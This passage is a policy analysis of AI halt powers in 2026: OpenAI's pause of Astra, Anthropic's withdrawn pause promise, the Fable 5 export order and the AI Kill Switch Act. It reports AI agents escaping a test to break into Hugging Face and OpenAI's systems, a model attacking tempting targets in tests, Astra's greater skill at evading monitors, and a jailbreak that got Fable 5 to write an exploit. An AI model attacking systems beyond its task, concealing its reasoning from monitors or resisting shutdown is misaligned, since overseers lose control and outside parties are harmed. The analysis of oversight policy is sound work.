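| Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products | No general halt |

The attack on Hugging Face, rather than the Astra finding, was probably the main trigger for the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The capability threshold led to further restrictions on Astra.

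OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a rule for this situation. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework calls for further development to stop once a model reaches a Critical level. OpenAI had also promised to add suitable safeguards to the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so and therefore had to work them out while Astra was already under development. By 18 August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

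OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, since projects that met the new security rules could continue. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that it had safeguards in place by the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September. That reading of the rule is reasonable, but it also suits OpenAI. If the rule applies only after confirmation, a developer can keep training a model during the weeks when it knows least about the danger.

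### Who decided, and what allowed the restart

OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause or approved the restart. Its executives probably decided, since an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends action to the company's leaders and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

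OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives little evidence for restarting the largest training run. It says only that the run resumed on 28 August after new safety and security requirements were in place. The company did not publish its conditions for restarting beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether the run met a fixed standard or the company changed the standard to fit the schedule.

As further evidence for releasing Astra, OpenAI cited a test it had built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with added targets that might tempt a model to attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the July attack, went after those targets in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

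This is a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, a model that attacked the targets 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. At a 3% rate, about 300 of every 10,000 agents would attack. OpenAI had also trained its models against the behaviour seen in July, so passing a test modelled on that behaviour may be weak evidence that they would avoid a new kind of failure.

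OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, and restricted its most advanced cyberattack skills to a smaller group of testers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, but added that it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. The increased difficulty of monitoring is a serious weakness in the new arrangements, because the 30-minute rule depends on monitors that read a model's reasoning.

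The pause shows that OpenAI can carry out a halt to its own disadvantage. It delayed its most valuable training, moved staff to security work and accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. But the main pause came after the harm, and the company alone chose what to stop, for how long and on what terms to resume. So far, the pause is better evidence that OpenAI can stop when it chooses than that it has a working halt power. The restrictions on Astra are a partial exception, because OpenAI imposed them before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. The company had already had a warning, though, when a different model from Astra's family broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

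### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was firmer. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise covered releases as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise from the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

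Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its chance to study the most capable models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

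The argument depends on how far a pause would set a developer back. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build a dangerous new model first. If the careless one builds it first, the chance of disaster is 10%. If the careful one does, the chance is 5% without a pause and 2% with one. With no pause, the overall risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10%, or 7.5%. A long pause that cut the careful developer's chance of being first to 30% would raise the risk slightly, to 7.6%. A short pause that cut it only to 45% would lower the risk to 6.4%.

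Anthropic's reasoning is therefore a good objection to an open-ended pause by one company, but a weak objection to a short one. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and still released a leading model in early September, without needing its rivals to stop too.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any developer's safety promises. They have a point, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer. Any developer can also claim that its rivals are less careful, and that claim could excuse all of them from stopping.

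A narrower promise remains. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, it applies only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Requiring a lead fits the company's reasoning, since a developer that is ahead can pause without giving up first place. But in a close race Anthropic could always conclude that it was not far enough ahead. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, so it can rewrite even this promise within weeks.

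The rest of the policy relies heavily on published risk reports and outside review. These can give the directors and the public more information about a danger without stopping any work.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

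The promise addresses the problem Anthropic raised, which is that a developer that only pauses may let a careless one take the lead. Joining a careful rival instead leaves one fewer competitor and adds the developer's staff and computers to the safer project.

OpenAI has never acted on the promise. It remains in the Charter, which the 2025 agreements with California and Delaware require the company to publish, but OpenAI has given little sign of how it now regards the promise, according to Not For Private Gain. Like Canada's power of disallowance, the promise has lapsed in practice, though no one has formally given it up. The closest OpenAI is publicly known to have come to joining a rival was in November 2023, when its directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic to survive a leadership crisis.

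The trigger may also have become impossible to agree on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had already reached AGI. If he is right, no rival can reach it first. Otherwise, someone at OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy, and then persuade investors and staff to help it win.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and describe how it would carry it out. A useful answer would specify who decides whether another project qualifies and what OpenAI's engineers would do the day after that decision.

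## When a government orders an AI model shut off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. By that night the company had switched both off for everyone. Congress had never passed a law for shutting off AI models, so the department used an export control law.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

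Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

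The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, while its older models stayed available.

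On 26 June Lutnick let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. Anthropic also trained a new automated filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

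The two sides settled these terms in private. Other developers can see what Anthropic conceded, but not what standard their own models would have to meet. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

### Whether the danger justified the order

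Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. If they were right, waiting even a few days could have been harmful, because a jailbreak can spread quickly once people know it exists.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that treating a narrow one as grounds for recall "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

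Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. A halt prevents only the harm that people could not do by other means. If a false halt costs $100 million and a missed one costs $1 billion, a halt is justified only when the chance of danger is above about 9%. If other models would let the same attackers do 95% of that harm anyway, the halt can prevent only $50 million of harm, and the threshold rises to about 67%.

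Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale. But its claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The government has published no evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not describe the evaluation.

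Officials had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but that reason did not justify withholding a written account from Anthropic, whose engineers had to fix the problem. On the public evidence, the order looks like a false halt. Amazon had found a real gap, since Anthropic trained a new filter to close it, but a quick repair with closer monitoring would probably have been enough.

### An export law applied to online access

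Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence might use.

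Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. More importantly, customers never received the model. They sent it prompts over the internet and got answers back, and the department had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

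The department's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because people can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

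No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said none had to.

The power may deter developers even if it would fail in court. Kessler said that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with voluntary testing before release. On 26 June another developer announced that it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. In the deterrence condition, the June order raised p for every American developer, and none of them can tell which conduct would lead to another order.

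### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many people suspected the order was a punishment. Anthropic had been selling its models to the military under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

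In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models because they were essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a saboteur. The day after the formal designation, Hegseth's under secretary wrote to Anthropic about a contract, saying "we are very close here".

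In September, an appeals court in Washington reached a different result on a second designation, made under a separate statute. It held, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for finding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Neither ruling concerns the June order.

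Some evidence connects the quarrel to the June export order. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Other evidence weighs against a connection. A different department issued the order, after a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors. Officials had also cleared Fable 5 for release days earlier and lifted the controls within three weeks, neither of which a government seeking revenge would have had much reason to do.

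The evidence therefore does not show that politics caused the June order. But Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" less than four months before, so few outsiders were going to accept a secret finding on trust. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggested that the department remedy this by publishing the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models had the same weakness.

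The Pentagon case also shows the value of hearing from the company first. The main fear in the four-page memo behind the first designation was that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic has no way to do this, as officials could have learned by asking, and the government's lawyers later stopped arguing that it could. OpenAI's directors likewise did not hear from Sam Altman before they fired him in 2023.

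### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government a purpose-built halt power. OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, before OpenAI knew what they had done.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers an AI system through an online service and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. The secretary of homeland security would update both definitions every year.

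Each company would have to keep the ability to stop its model from running, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model (throttling), disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version. The sponsors describe throttling as a requirement, but the draft only requires the secretary to consider it.

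The secretary could order any proportionate action after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
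- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

This trigger is too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. It requires an incident to have already happened, so the secretary could not act on a test showing that a model was about to become dangerous. The June order would not have met the requirement, because nobody had reported any harm from Fable 5, and tricking a model into helping is a different problem from a model pursuing its own goal.

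The break-in at Hugging Face might not count either. The draft excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test. The draft also covers companies for the technology they offer to others, and the research model that drove the attack was not on sale. Congress could fix both problems by explicitly covering internal models and by ending the testing exemption as soon as a model leaves its test environment.

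The loss-of-control ground sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that rewrites a safety setting without permission might qualify even if an engineer reversed the change a minute later. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objects that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the case, since the secretary must make a finding, consult two other officials and order something proportionate. But if minor incidents are common, a hostile secretary could nearly always find one at a company the administration disliked. Politicians can stretch a loose ground a long way, as Peru's Congress has done with "moral incapacity". Requiring serious or imminent harm would deal with most of this objection.

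A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations would cost up to $2 million a day. The larger fine would be a serious threat to a company near the $500 million threshold, whose covered revenue averages about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 million a day from a model could pay the fine and still keep $30 million a day. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably be a more effective threat against the largest developers.

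The bill had not become law by late November. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Europe's power and the American states

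Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before using this power, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission can then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This resembles the bargain that ended the June dispute, except that it can happen while the model is still running.

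The Act as adopted in 2024 let the Commission enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, so the power is at most four months old. It is better suited to a slow disagreement over safeguards than to an emergency, because a developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The power covers only the European market, which makes an order easier to carry out than Lutnick's, because a company can usually tell which country a user is in more easily than the user's nationality.

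The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law, for example, gives no official the power to order a model shut off. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Information disclosed under these laws can still prompt a halt elsewhere.

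### Safeguards for an emergency order

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act (July draft) | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A general risk of foreign military use, without technical details | A report to Congress, with no deadline | The Commission must state its grounds |
| Proportion | Covered every foreign national | Action must fit the nature and immediacy of the incident | Action must be "necessary and appropriate" |
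| Time limit | None ("until further notice") | None | None |
| Appeal | Apply for a licence or sue | Ask the secretary within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing beforehand unless urgent, then the EU courts |
| Drills | None | None required | None required |
| Restart | Private negotiation | No rule | No set test |

The Atlantic Council proposes that an emergency order should require a written finding of broad, continuing harm, reach the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and expire after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence. The written finding is the most useful of these requirements. An expiry date would prevent an order from lasting for months without review, but it would not have shortened the 18-day order in June.

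An early, independent check would have helped more. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and order a temporary remedy. It would then have 30 days to publish a full decision. Three days is too short to evaluate a model from scratch, but may be enough to test one reported jailbreak if the agency examined the model before release. Rasser would also match the remedy to the danger, so a narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order.

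Rules for shutdown orders also need to cover missed deadlines. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary has five days to answer a company's petition, and an unanswered petition counts as refused, so the department loses nothing by ignoring it. Under Rasser's plan, the order lapses when the deadline passes, which could tempt a developer to withhold evidence until then. A fair rule would let the order lapse only if the developer had given the evaluators everything they asked for.

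The petition goes to the same secretary who issued the order. South Korea's Constitutional Court was a good check because it judged charges that another body had brought. The Atlantic Council proposes a similar division, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, would make a written finding before another office could enforce a restriction. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, the commerce secretary can dismiss its head at will, and Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30. It would need protected funding and leaders with fixed terms before its findings could reassure a company the administration had attacked.

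None of the three designs requires a rehearsal. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, a dormant fault it would have found in a drill that asked engineers to cut off one group of customers within 90 minutes. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but it requires the department to inspect the result only after a real order. A yearly test of partial and complete shut-offs on a copy of the system would take little effort compared with dealing with an order that cannot be carried out as written.

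An order should also state what test a model must pass to return and who will run it. The Kill Switch Act usefully requires the company to preserve the model's weights and records, which keeps both an investigation and a restart possible. The June order made repairs harder because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and some of them may have been the people best able to make those repairs.

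### Customers who depend on the model

Legion told the court that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). But the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, and most customers could go back to an older Claude model. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

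TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act could disrupt services that depend on the model. The draft bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. Switching to an earlier version of the model is probably the best protection, provided that version does not have the same fault. Customers need to test the switch too, since software built around one model may fail with another.

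When the government was the customer, it recognized that users need time to switch. In March the Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, even though it had just called Claude a significant supply chain risk, while the public was given only an evening in June. An emergency can justify the difference, but the order should then include a finding that the danger was too urgent to allow more time.

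### What an order cannot reach

A halt order works when the company that receives it runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic already supplies models to the Pentagon, and once a model is installed on the military's systems, the company cannot see how it is used, change it or shut it down. An order to halt such a model would have to go to whoever operates the computers, but the Kill Switch Act is aimed mainly at the company that sells access.

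Models with published weights are even harder to shut off. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese family of models whose weights anyone can download. The US government could tell American cloud companies to stop hosting such a model, and the EU could tell its developer to withdraw it from sale in Europe, but neither could delete the copies on private machines. Lieu argued for his bill by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)), the kind of model that a kill switch can stop.

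A government that wants to control a model with published weights has to act before publication. It cannot use the Kill Switch Act for this, because the Act's emergency power begins only after an incident. It could use reviews before release, but in the United States these remain voluntary under an executive order that Trump signed ten days before Lutnick sent his letter.
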